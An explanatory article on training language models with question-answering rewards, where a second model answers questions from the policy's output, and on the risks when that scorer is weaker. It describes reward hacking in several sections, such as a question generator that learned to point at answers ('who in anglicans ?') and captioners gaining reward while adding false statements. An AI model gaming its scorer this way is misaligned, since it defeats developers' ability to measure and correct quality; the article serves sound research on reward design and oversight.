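# Question-answering models as reward signals, and the risks when the scorer is weaker than the model it trains

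## What is a question-answering reward, and when is the scorer weaker than the policy?

A question-answering reward trains one language model by having a second model answer questions from what the first has written. The first model earns reward when the answers are right. In the simplest case, image captioning, the first model writes a caption for a photograph. The second model, which handles only text, receives the caption and the question "What colour is the frisbee?" but not the photograph. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the second model can answer "red", and the caption earns a point. If the caption mentions only some people in a park, the second model has to guess. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this frisbee question to explain its captioning system.

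A good caption has no single correct wording, so it can't be scored by word-by-word comparison, but a question about the photograph does have a correct answer. The method therefore measures a caption's quality by counting how many questions the scorer answers correctly from it. Training relies only on this count. If the scorer misreads the caption, guesses well or is swayed by the phrasing, the policy that writes the captions can get a higher reward without describing the photograph any better. This problem is probably worse when the scorer is weaker than the policy, though "weaker" can mean several things.

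### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

In reinforcement learning, a language model samples several outputs for a prompt, and a program or another model gives each output a numerical score. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, reinforcement learning needs no text for the model to imitate, so everything the model learns about the task comes from the scores.

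The model in training is the *policy*. *Scorer* is a general word for any model whose output serves as the reward. There are several kinds:

- An *answerer* is a separate question-answering model that must answer questions using the policy's output. Its success is the reward.
- A *judge* is a language model that receives an output and a direct request to say how good it is.
- A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion or matches a known answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, include under this name programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, test suites that run generated code, and language models that check a response against a reference.
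- A *reward model* is a model that developers have trained, usually on human preferences between pairs of responses, to give an output a numerical score.

The kinds overlap. For example, a language model can score a response using a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each marked as met or not met. The model checks specific criteria, as a verifier does, but uses its own judgment to mark them, as a judge does. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 7 out of 10.

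Most of the relevant experiments turn scores into updates with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage, the quantity that decides how strongly training reinforces it, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation + a tiny constant).

Suppose the policy writes four captions and only one leads the answerer to "red". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful caption gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the photograph. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so the successful caption still gets 1.73 if it never mentioned the colour and the answerer happened to guess "red".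 This is *false credit*, a reward for an output or a criterion that does not deserve it. Gupta and Joshi call it a false positive, and note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Many set-ups also include a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, write the objective as the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty restrains the policy whether it is moving towards better writing or towards a quirk of the scorer, because it does not measure quality.

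### The score and the thing it stands for

The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that the developer wants but cannot measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap for an output as the true reward minus the proxy reward. The gap does little harm as long as the two rewards rank outputs in the same order. It becomes a problem when training shifts the policy towards outputs with a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

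*Reward hacking*, or "gaming the scorer", means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise quality. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where true performance falls, a formal definition that Wang and colleagues adopt from earlier work. The broader sense is more useful here, because if a policy gains points while its writing stays the same, the score has already stopped tracking quality. *Overoptimisation* is the later stage, when training continues past the point where quality starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises. Neither term implies intent. A policy that has never represented the scorer as something to fool will still drift towards exploiting the scorer's errors if doing so raises its reward.

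To notice any of this, the experimenter needs a *reference score*, a second measurement from a stronger judge, a panel of judges or people, which is used only to check the policy and never to train it. For example, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) used one verifier to supply the reward and had three frontier models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same responses against the same rubrics. They treat this panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Compared with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs passes and fails equally. The researchers consider this within the range of agreement between human graders. Such a reference score can reveal a large divergence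 from the proxy, but it cannot settle whether a small one is real, and it will miss any mistake that the panel shares with the training verifier.

### An answerer uses the output, a judge gives an opinion of it

A judge's score depends on what the judge favours. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists three documented biases of language models used as judges: they favour an answer for its position in the prompt, its length, or its resemblance to their own writing. An answerer instead uses the caption to answer a question, and a program compares its answer with the known one, so the answerer never has to rate quality.

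A fact-checking system shows how much changing the scorer's task can matter. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a policy to break a claim into smaller questions and wanted to reward only the questions that mattered. They first asked a language model to rate each question's relevance, but it gave about 0.9 to almost all of them, including some that led to the wrong verdict. Instead, they had the scoring model reach a verdict on the claim from all the answers, then again with one answer left out. A question earns full credit if removing its answer turns a right verdict into a wrong one. A language model still does the scoring, but the score now depends on how the question affects the verdict.

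This is why developers describe such rewards as objective, which is fair for the last step, the comparison with the answer key, but less so for the earlier steps. Another model usually chooses the questions, and the answerer may guess, know the answer without the caption, or misread an accurate caption. A false statement that no question touches does not lower the reward, and *CCCaption* (2026) reports that the CapRL captioner invented somewhat more than the model it started from. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor system, calls the answerer's signal "hard-to-hack" but adds a length term that lowers the reward for captions of more than 2,048 tokens (word fragments), because a padded caption is more likely to contain whatever the questions ask for.

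The boundary isn't sharp either, because a judge deciding whether a caption "states the colour of the frisbee" is doing something close to answering a question from the caption.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

The most familiar meaning of "weaker" is *less capable*, and the capability that matters for a reward is scoring. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study of models that argue before a judge, gives the example of GPT-4-Turbo debaters and a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. Researchers usually establish the capability gap from general benchmarks, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does for its debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and judges as small as 4 billion parameters. The paper acknowledges that this method is rough, and parameter counts are an even rougher measure. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate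 verifiers on medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, nominally the larger model, agreed on 61.9%.

A scorer can also be as large as the policy but *trained on different data or for a different task*. Xing and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter reward model, in the same size class as the policy, to judge detailed captions, and it favoured short ones. They attributed this to its training on captions from text-to-image datasets, which tend to name only the main objects. It is not clear that more parameters alone would have fixed this.

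Finally, a scorer can be weaker because it has *less information*. One arrangement in the 2024 debate study uses GPT-4-Turbo in every role but withholds from the judge the text that the question is about. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call such a judge artificially limited in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They added mathematics, coding and logic tasks on which the judge and debaters have the same material and differ only in skill, because they thought the gap between people and future AI systems would probably extend to many abilities and results from hidden texts alone might not carry over. Their own comparisons of debate with direct answering gave different results on the two kinds of task.

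The answerer that scores a captioner is deliberately not shown the photograph. If it could see the photograph, it could name the frisbee's colour whatever the caption said, and the reward would no longer depend on the caption. The answer key supplies some of the missing information. If the caption wrongly calls the frisbee blue, the answerer will answer "blue" where the key lists "red", and the caption earns nothing for that question. The key doesn't cover details that the questions leave out, and on those the answerer is no better protected against errors than a judge with neither the photograph nor a key.

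CapRL's answerer is a poor example of a scorer that is weaker than the policy. The answerer is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the policy is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model of the same family and nominal size with vision added.

### Weaker than the policy, or weaker than the best judge?

Studies differ, not always explicitly, in what they compare a "weak" scorer against. Mahmoud and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini the weak verifier because it agrees with the frontier panel on only 76 to 83% of criteria, while their strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agrees on 92%. Their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is probably less capable than GPT-4o-mini. When they repeated the experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, they still called GPT-4o-mini "the weak verifier", since the label did not refer to the policy.

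| Study | Model whose output is scored | Scorer | Sense in which the scorer is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as answerer | Has no access to the image |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; also 14B and 32B | GPT-4o-mini, as verifier | Agrees less with a frontier panel than other verifiers do |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5 (no training) | Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro 1.0, as judge | Less capable than the debaters; on some tasks also lacks the source article |

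People confuse a scorer that is weaker than the best available judge with one that is weaker than the policy, partly because the first is easier to measure. Anyone with access to a better judge can compute the scorer's agreement with it as a single percentage, whereas comparing the scorer with the policy means weighing skill at marking against skill at writing. Another reason is that when the policy is the most capable model in existence, a scorer less capable than the policy is normally less capable than the best available judge as well. But a scorer for a 7-billion-parameter policy can be less capable than the best judge and still more capable than the policy.

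If a scorer is weaker only than the best judge, a developer can fix the problem by switching to a better scorer, but this is no longer possible once the policy is more capable than every available scorer. Researchers who study the oversight of very capable systems are concerned with this second case, and experiments with small policies and cheap verifiers provide only indirect evidence about it.

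### Why developers use small scorers at all

Better scorers usually exist for the policies in published experiments, but researchers use weaker ones mostly because every output the policy samples, at every training step, needs a score. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 training prompts, 16 responses to each, and five passes through the data, which comes to about a million responses. The reference panel marked responses to only 300 test prompts every 25 steps, or roughly 6,000 responses over a run. Mahmoud and colleagues say the price of stronger verifiers is partly why weak, cheap ones remain common.

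*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge to find the first wrong step in a piece of work, with a specialised model that returns only a probability for each step. In October 2026, the judge cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand items, and the specialised model cost $0.06 to $0.73. Scoring a medical answer is a different task, so these figures show only the scale of the cost difference.

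Delay may matter more than money. The median wait in the same comparison was 7 to 10 seconds for the judge and about 0.3 seconds for the specialised model, and the policy cannot learn from a group of outputs until it has their scores. Xu and colleagues think strong judges that reason at length are too slow to score every response during training, even with ample hardware. They also report that faster scorers can be less accurate. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices subtle differences in content, a leading reward model of 8 billion parameters chose the better response 46.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9% of the time.

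Developers who run the judge on their own machines need extra hardware for it. *RollPacker* (2025) notes that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their processors, such as a quarter, for the judge, and that much of this capacity sits idle. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding GPT-OSS-120B as judge lengthened training from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. The paper calls this a moderate increase of about 33%, but the run also needed five processors instead of four, so total processor time rose by about 66%.

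Question-answering rewards multiply the number of calls again, because the scorer answers several questions for each output. Roy Dipta and colleagues cut their training pool from about 17,000 claims to 5,000 for this reason, and Xing and colleagues say their 3-billion-parameter answerer made training highly efficient.

Researchers sometimes choose a weaker scorer for reasons other than cost. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used prover–verifier games, in which one model writes solutions and another checks them, to make language models' outputs easier to follow. They chose a small verifier so that the policy had to write solutions a limited reader could check. A more capable verifier would have put less pressure on the policy to write clearly.

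## How are an answerer's replies turned into a reward?

Every question-answering reward needs questions, a known answer to each, and a rule that turns the answerer's replies into a number. Designers have chosen these parts in different ways since at least 2017, and each choice changes how a policy can raise its reward without writing better. The early designs used networks far smaller than today's language models, but later systems kept much of the early designs' structure.

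### Word overlap with a known answer

In *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a small recurrent network to take a Wikipedia passage and a phrase from it, and write a question that the phrase answers. Given a passage about the Norman conquest and the phrase "1066", it wrote "in what year was the battle of hastings fought?"

They passed each question and its passage to an answerer, a network called Multi-Perspective Context Matching (MPCM). They had trained MPCM on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. MPCM marks the first and last words of its answer in the passage, and the reward is the F1 score between that answer and the original phrase.

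F1 measures how many words two pieces of text share, and it combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the known answer. Recall is the share of the known answer's words that also occur in the reply. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the known answer is "duke william ii" and the answerer replies "william ii of normandy". Two of the reply's four words match, so precision is 0.5. Two of the known answer's three words match, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. A perfect match scores 1 and a reply with no words in common scores 0.

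Partial credit is useful when the answerer finds the right place in the passage but includes an extra word. However, F1 compares words, not meanings. If the answerer replied "king harold ii", the man William defeated, the question would still earn 0.33 because both names contain "ii". The answerer's mistakes can also lower the reward of a good question. On questions written by people, MPCM's average F1 was 70.5 out of 100.

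Yuan and colleagues expected the policy to learn shortcuts, such as asking very easy questions or ones that exploited quirks in MPCM. The most obvious shortcut was to put the answer in the question, so they blocked their network from copying the answer's words from the passage. They also tried adding a fluency reward from a separate language model trained on more than 80,000 human-written questions, which gave higher rewards to more predictable sequences of words. When they combined the two rewards, they weighted the answerer's at 0.5 and the fluency reward at 0.25.

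Before each update, the reward was normalized by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. GRPO compares rewards among replies to the same prompt, so a policy gets no extra credit for an easy prompt.

In this design the answerer has access to the passage, and the policy's question only specifies what to look for. In rewards for summaries and captions, the designer instead fixes the questions in advance, and the policy's output has to supply the information needed to answer them.

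### Filling in the blanks from a summary

Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, trained a policy to summarise CNN news articles by selecting words from them. Each article came with human-written highlights, and a program turned each sentence of the highlights into a question by removing one word. For example, removing "Ebola", "land" or "Liberia" from "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday" gives three different questions. The program removed a name if the sentence had one, and otherwise removed the main word, usually a verb.

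The answerer was a small network that learned to answer these questions. It received the summary and the sentence with the blank, and gave a probability to every word on a long list of possible answers. For K questions, the reward is

R = (1/K) × the sum of log P(correct answer | summary, question).

If the answerer gives "Ebola" a probability of 0.5, that question contributes −0.69 to the reward, and at a probability of 0.05 it contributes −3.0. The reward is never positive, and a better summary brings it closer to zero.

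This variant rewards a summary according to the log-probability the answerer assigns to the correct answer, so the answerer never has to choose one answer and nothing marks it right or wrong. That helps when the answerer is poor. The 2018 answerer picked the correct name for only 13 to 16% of questions about articles outside its training set, so a right-or-wrong reward would have given the summarizer nothing to learn from on most summaries. The disadvantage is that a summary can earn a large reward without making the answerer correct. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% adds 1.6 to the log-probability, as much as raising it from 20% to 100%.

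The answer key is still necessary here because the designer has to know which word's probability to reward. Rewarding the answerer's confidence in whichever word it rated most probable would remove the need for the key, but it would reward a summary just as much for making the answerer confident in a wrong word as in the right one.

The question reward was one of four terms. The others rewarded summaries for sharing pairs of words with the human highlights, for selecting consecutive words, and for staying close to a set length. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) kept a similar mixture, added Daily Mail articles, and used up to ten questions per article.

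They also measured how many of the questions an answerer could get right with no text at all. The results depended heavily on which word the program had removed:

| Removed word | New articles: no text | New articles: words from the human summary | Training articles: no text | Training articles: words from the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 15.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 85.2% |
| Subject or object | 24.4% | 48.6% | 49.7% | 69.3% |
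| Main word of the sentence | 34.9% | 44.9% | 68.1% | 76.9% |

On new articles, a good summary improved the answerer's accuracy by 38 percentage points when the missing word was a name, but by only 10 when it was the sentence's main word. A reader can often guess a missing verb from the rest of the sentence, so these questions test the summary less well. Arumae and Liu recommend using names as the missing words.

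The figures for the training articles are more worrying, because those are the articles used to compute the policy's reward. An answerer with no text got 61% of the names right, probably because it had memorised many of them during its own training, so a good summary could add only 24 percentage points. A designer who checks the questions only on new articles would overestimate how much the reward depends on the summary.

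Both versions need a human summary for every training article. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* by training a policy on question-answering metrics that use no reference summary. They wanted to replace ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, because it favours similar wording and takes too little account of readability. Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) also used question-answering rewards, to continue training summarisers that had first learned from examples.

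Without a reference summary, the questions have to come from the article. This lets a policy train on articles that nobody has summarised, but the questions can also cover minor details, because they are no longer limited to what a human editor chose to keep in the highlights.

### Multiple-choice questions about an image

CapRL, the captioning system from the frisbee example, uses the same idea with modern language models. Its answerer, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives a caption and a multiple-choice question about the image, and replies with a letter.

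The answerer's instructions are to rely strictly on the caption and ignore any other knowledge. They include two solved examples with a fifth option, that the caption does not contain the answer. In one, the caption mentions a child waving a British flag, and the question is what colour the flag is. The correct response is the fifth option, although most people know the flag's colours. The caption should earn a point only if it names the colours, but a 3-billion-parameter model may not always follow the instructions.

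A reply earns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The caption's reward is the average over N questions:

R(caption) = (1/N) × the sum of r(answerer's reply to question k, with its options shuffled), for k = 1 to N.

A program draws the N questions at random from those available for the image. Each image has at most five questions, so when N = 8 the answerer gets some of them more than once, with the options in a new order each time.

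Multiple choice is simple to mark and avoids the partial credit that F1 gives to a wrong answer, such as the wrong king's name, when it shares words with the correct one. But it makes guessing easier, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Shuffling deals with a different problem. Like judges, answerers can favour an option for its position. If the answerer chose C whenever it was unsure, a question whose correct answer was always C would give a point to every caption, however poor. Shuffling means that such an answerer is right only some of the time, and averaging over several draws then reduces the remaining noise. If a caption allows the answerer to get a proportion p of questions right, and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

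√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.5 with one draw, 0.25 with four and 0.18 with eight. Xing and colleagues found that captioners trained with N = 4 averaged 48.4 on five benchmarks, against 47.3 for those trained with N = 1, and that N = 8 gave no further improvement. They attribute the poor result for N = 1 to the answerer's preference for certain options.

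### Writing and filtering the questions

A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the CapRL questions. For each image, it produced five questions with four options each and marked the correct option in each. If it misread the image, the answer key would be wrong and an accurate caption would lose points.

Xing and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-VL-3B to filter the questions. In its simplest form, the filter keeps a question q with answer a only if

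V(q, image) = a and V(q) ≠ a,

where V is the filtering model's reply. The model has to answer correctly when it sees the image and incorrectly when it doesn't.

The first condition removes many questions with a wrong answer key, because a second model has to agree with the answer. It also removes questions that are too hard for a 3-billion-parameter model. The second condition removes questions that need no image, such as the colour of a banana, which is much easier to guess than the colour of a frisbee. Most models would answer "yellow", so a caption would get credit for that question even if it never mentioned the banana.

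The filtering model answered each question four times with the image and four times without it, and the options were reordered each time. A single attempt would be unreliable, because a model guessing among four options would be right without the image a quarter of the time, and a good question would then be rejected. Xing and colleagues kept the questions on which the model's accuracy was high with the image and low without it, which left about 75,000 images.

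A captioner trained on 20,000 examples with questions the filter had rejected scored 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on 20,000 examples with questions it had kept. The difference is small, but the filter was strict, and some of the rejected questions were only slightly easier to guess than the accepted ones. A training set full of very easily guessed questions would probably lower scores more.

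Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model used to filter the questions, is also the model from which the policy starts. The policy could therefore mostly answer the remaining questions from the image before any training, and the reward mainly teaches it to write down information it can already extract from the image. Xing and colleagues similarly describe the effect as helping the model use knowledge it already has.

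The filter tests only which questions Qwen2.5-VL-3B can answer from its own knowledge, without the caption. That is a reasonable substitute for testing the closely related Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But if a developer switched to a much larger answerer and kept the same questions, the new answerer could answer some of them without reading the caption. This more capable scorer could then give more false credit than the old one, unless the developer ran the filter again.

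### Video and image generation

CapRL++ extends the reward to video. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B first on images and then on short clips, mostly under 30 seconds. They used both Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions, so that the set would not reflect only one model's tendencies. Some video questions are about general content, such as what a woman is holding in her left hand, and others are about time, such as when a man first opens a blue door.

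The reward for a video caption has three terms:

R = R(accuracy) + α × R(format) + β × R(length).

The accuracy term is the same average as before, with N = 8. The length term discourages very long captions. A program computes the format term from the caption's timestamps. It multiplies the share of valid timestamps by 0.5, then adds 0.5 if the start times are in chronological order. A timestamp is invalid if, for example, the event ends before it starts. A caption with four timestamps, three of them valid and all in order, would get 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.875.

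This program does not use the video, so a caption with entirely invented times could still get full marks for format. Only the questions about time test whether the door opened at the time given in the caption.

Yang and colleagues also reversed the method to train image generators. The policy generates an image from a written prompt, and the answerer, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the image without the prompt. If the prompt asks for a ginger cat, one question might be what colour the cat is. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and the text model Qwen3-8B filtered them, keeping those it answered correctly with the prompt and incorrectly without it. The reward is the answerer's accuracy on these questions. Because the answerer has to interpret an image, its visual errors affect the reward as well as its reading errors.

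| Design | What the policy produces | Answerer | Source of the questions | What an answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A question about a passage | MPCM, which also reads the passage | The policy itself | F1 with the known answer |
| Arumae and Liu | Words selected from a news article | A small network trained on the same kind of question | Human highlights with a word removed | Log-probability of the correct word |
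| Xing and colleagues | An image caption | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1 or 0 |
| Yang and colleagues, video | A caption with timestamps | A language model that cannot see the video | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini 3 Flash | 1 or 0, plus format and length terms |
| Yang and colleagues, image generation | An image | Qwen3-VL-8B, which does not see the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 1 or 0 |

### From four scores to an update

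Suppose a captioner writes four captions of the same image, and the answerer uses each one to attempt four questions. It gets one right from caption A, two from B, two from C and three from D. The rewards are 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75.

The mean is 0.50. The differences from the mean are −0.25, 0, 0 and +0.25, so the variance is (0.0625 + 0 + 0 + 0.0625)/4 = 0.03125 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the GRPO advantages:

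| Caption | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −1.41 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +1.41 |

Only A and D affect the update, apart from any KL penalty.

The advantages depend on how the captions compare with each other, not on how good they are overall. If the rewards had been 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00, the advantages would have been the same. This is useful early in training, when most captions are poor and the policy needs to learn which are slightly better.

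It also means that GRPO can turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose the answerer could get half of all possible questions right from any of the four captions, and each caption had its own random draw of questions. A caption would then score 0.25 or less 31% of the time and 0.75 or more another 31%. These equally good captions could easily produce the rewards in the table, and D would still get an advantage of +1.41. Over thousands of images such luck tends to cancel out because it doesn't favour any particular way of writing, but the policy can learn to exploit an error that consistently favours one.

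### A false statement that no question covers

Suppose caption C includes the sentence "A brown dog is asleep under the bench", but the image contains no dog. None of the questions is about dogs or benches, so C still has a reward of 0.50 and an advantage of 0, the same as the accurate caption B.

The same sentence would do more harm in caption D. D would still have a reward of 0.75 and an advantage of +1.41, and GRPO applies that advantage to the whole caption, so the update would make the sentence about the dog more probable along with the details that raised the reward.

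Even when a question covers a statement, the reward doesn't penalise a false statement more than a missing one. Calling the red frisbee blue earns 0 for that question, and so does leaving the colour out if the answerer correctly replies that the caption gives no answer. A policy that assigns a 30% probability to red can therefore expect 0.3 points for writing "red" and 0 for leaving the colour out. If the answerer guesses among the four colours despite its instructions, leaving the colour out earns about 0.25 on average, so writing "red" is still slightly better. The CapRL formula doesn't subtract points for wrong answers, as some exams do to discourage guessing.

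The reward does encourage some accuracy, because the policy writes its caption without access to the questions. A question could be about the frisbee or the trees, so the policy does best by describing both correctly. This may explain why a few questions are enough. Xing and colleagues' captioners averaged 48.0 on five benchmarks when trained with one question per image, 48.5 with three, and 40.6 before this training. But these benchmarks also score captions through questions, so they are better at measuring how much useful detail a caption contains than how many false statements it adds.

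This protection extends only to the kinds of detail that the questions tend to cover. The model that wrote them had to produce multiple-choice questions with one clear answer, which is much easier for colours, numbers and printed text than for how people in a photograph are related or what happened before it was taken. A captioner could therefore add guesses about relationships or earlier events to every caption and rarely lose a point.

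## What happened when policies were trained against an answerer?

Yuan and colleagues expected their question generator to learn shortcuts, but they didn't have people rate its questions, so they couldn't tell whether a higher reward meant a better question. Two years later, Hosking and Riedel rebuilt the system and had people rate its questions (*Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, 2019). Most later experiments with answerers went better than Hosking and Riedel's, though not on every measure.

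### An early warning

Hosking and Riedel used a policy with the same architecture as Yuan and colleagues' network. After it had learned to write questions from human examples, they continued its training with several rewards. One was the F1 score of the answerer, which was now a network called QANet instead of MPCM. Another, also used by Yuan and colleagues, was a language model's fluency reward, which was higher when the question had lower *perplexity*, meaning more predictable wording. A third came from a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a person or the policy wrote a question. Three workers then rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer.

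| Reward | Change in answerer's F1 | Change in perplexity | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Answerer | +3.9 | +226 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Answerer and language model | +2.0 | −16.3 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both, plus a discriminator that keeps learning | +1.3 | −6.2 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
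| Human-written questions | – | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

When the answerer supplied the only reward, its F1 rose by 3.9 points, but the questions became much less like normal English. One passage named John and Charles Wesley as founders of the Methodist church, with the word "anglicans" in brackets after their names. The starting policy generated "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders?", a clumsy but recognisable question about the passage. After training, the policy generated "who in anglicans ?", and Hosking and Riedel concluded that it had learned to point at the answer's location. The answerer, QANet, could apparently find the answer from a word next to it, so the policy could earn the reward without producing a proper question.

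People did not rate this version of the policy, but they did rate the version trained on the answerer and the language model together. Both of its automatic scores improved, while both human ratings fell. For the Wesley passage, the language model's reward made the wording more predictable but did not improve the question. The policy asked "who are the writings of the church 's founders?", which is more grammatical than "who in anglicans ?" but makes no sense.

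The ratings can't show how much of the fall the answerer caused. The policy that also trained against a discriminator did about as badly, and Hosking and Riedel think the discriminator's reward mostly added noise. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the extra training, whatever the reward was.

Across all the rated questions, the answerer's score had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings of relevance. The score was good at identifying the very worst questions but poor at separating mediocre questions from good ones. Good questions usually scored well, but so did some that weren't good. Hosking and Riedel suggest using the answerer to filter or rank finished questions instead of training the policy on its score.

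This experiment gives reason for caution about answerers in general, but it doesn't show that a weaker answerer is worse. Hosking and Riedel did not compare QANet's ability with the policy's, and the two networks did different tasks. The policy received the answer and wrote a question, while QANet received the question and looked for the answer.

In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) cited this result and tried to design a reward to avoid the problem. They wanted questions a curious reader might ask, with an answer somewhere in the surrounding paragraph but not in the sentence just read. The policy was a small Transformer and the answerer was BERT, an early language model. The reward was BERT's confidence that it had found an answer in the paragraph, minus its confidence that it had found one in the sentence. There was no answer key, so a question could earn a high reward even if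 BERT was confidently wrong.

As intended, training raised BERT's confidence on the paragraph from 52.1 to 56.0 and lowered it on the sentence from 57.9 to 55.9. Three English speakers then rated questions for 50 samples on a scale of 1 to 5. Average relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65, but soundness, or how much sense the question made, fell from 3.21 to 3.09. With so few samples, neither change means much. Human-written questions scored much higher, at 3.91 for relevance and 4.49 for soundness. The balanced reward may have prevented a collapse like the one in the Wesley example, but it did little to improve the questions.

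### Summaries that people preferred

Scialom and colleagues reported that summarisers trained on question-answering metrics wrote better summaries than those trained on ROUGE, according to both people and automatic measures. However, ROUGE has known faults as a reward, so a summariser can beat one trained on ROUGE without improving much on its own performance before reinforcement learning.

In *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues (2021) made the more useful comparison, between each summariser before and after training with an answerer. The policies were GPT-2, BART and PEGASUS, language models already trained to summarise news articles and chat conversations. The answerer was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It was probably less capable in general than BART or PEGASUS, although the researchers did not test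 this.

For their reward, a separate model wrote questions from the human summary, and DistilBERT tried to answer them from the policy's summary. The reward fell if the policy's summary left out important facts. The same model also wrote questions from the policy's summary, and DistilBERT tried to answer those from the human one. In one of their examples, a faulty summary claimed that both friends in a conversation were preparing a play, when only one was. A question such as "Who is preparing the play?" would get different answers from the two summaries, lowering the reward. CapRL's reward has no equivalent check, because all its questions come from the image rather than the caption.

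Six experts in language processing compared summaries of 60 documents, half of them conversations and half news articles. Three experts judged the summaries of each document. For overall quality, which covered fluency and brevity as well as content, the majority preferred the newly trained BART on 34 documents and the original on 10. For PEGASUS, the figures were 27 and 9. The experts also found the new summaries more factually consistent, by 31 to 7 for BART and 30 to 12 for PEGASUS. The remaining cases had no clear winner.

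Gaming probably doesn't explain these preferences, because the experts had the original documents and weren't using DistilBERT's answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the answerer's contribution, because the original models received no extra training. The reward also drew on human summaries, so the policies may have benefited from more practice at matching those. BART's ROUGE-1 score against the human summaries of conversations also rose, from 52.9 to 55.5.

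Several things could explain why this went better than Hosking and Riedel's experiment. The policies wrote much better to begin with, and the training algorithm discouraged them from changing much. The two-way questions also penalized false statements. Gunasekara and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### CapRL's own results

Xing and colleagues evaluated their trained captioner, CapRL-3B, with Prism, a framework that works much like the training reward. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9% for the starting model to 48.3% for CapRL-3B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the same family with 24 times as many parameters, also scored 48.3%.

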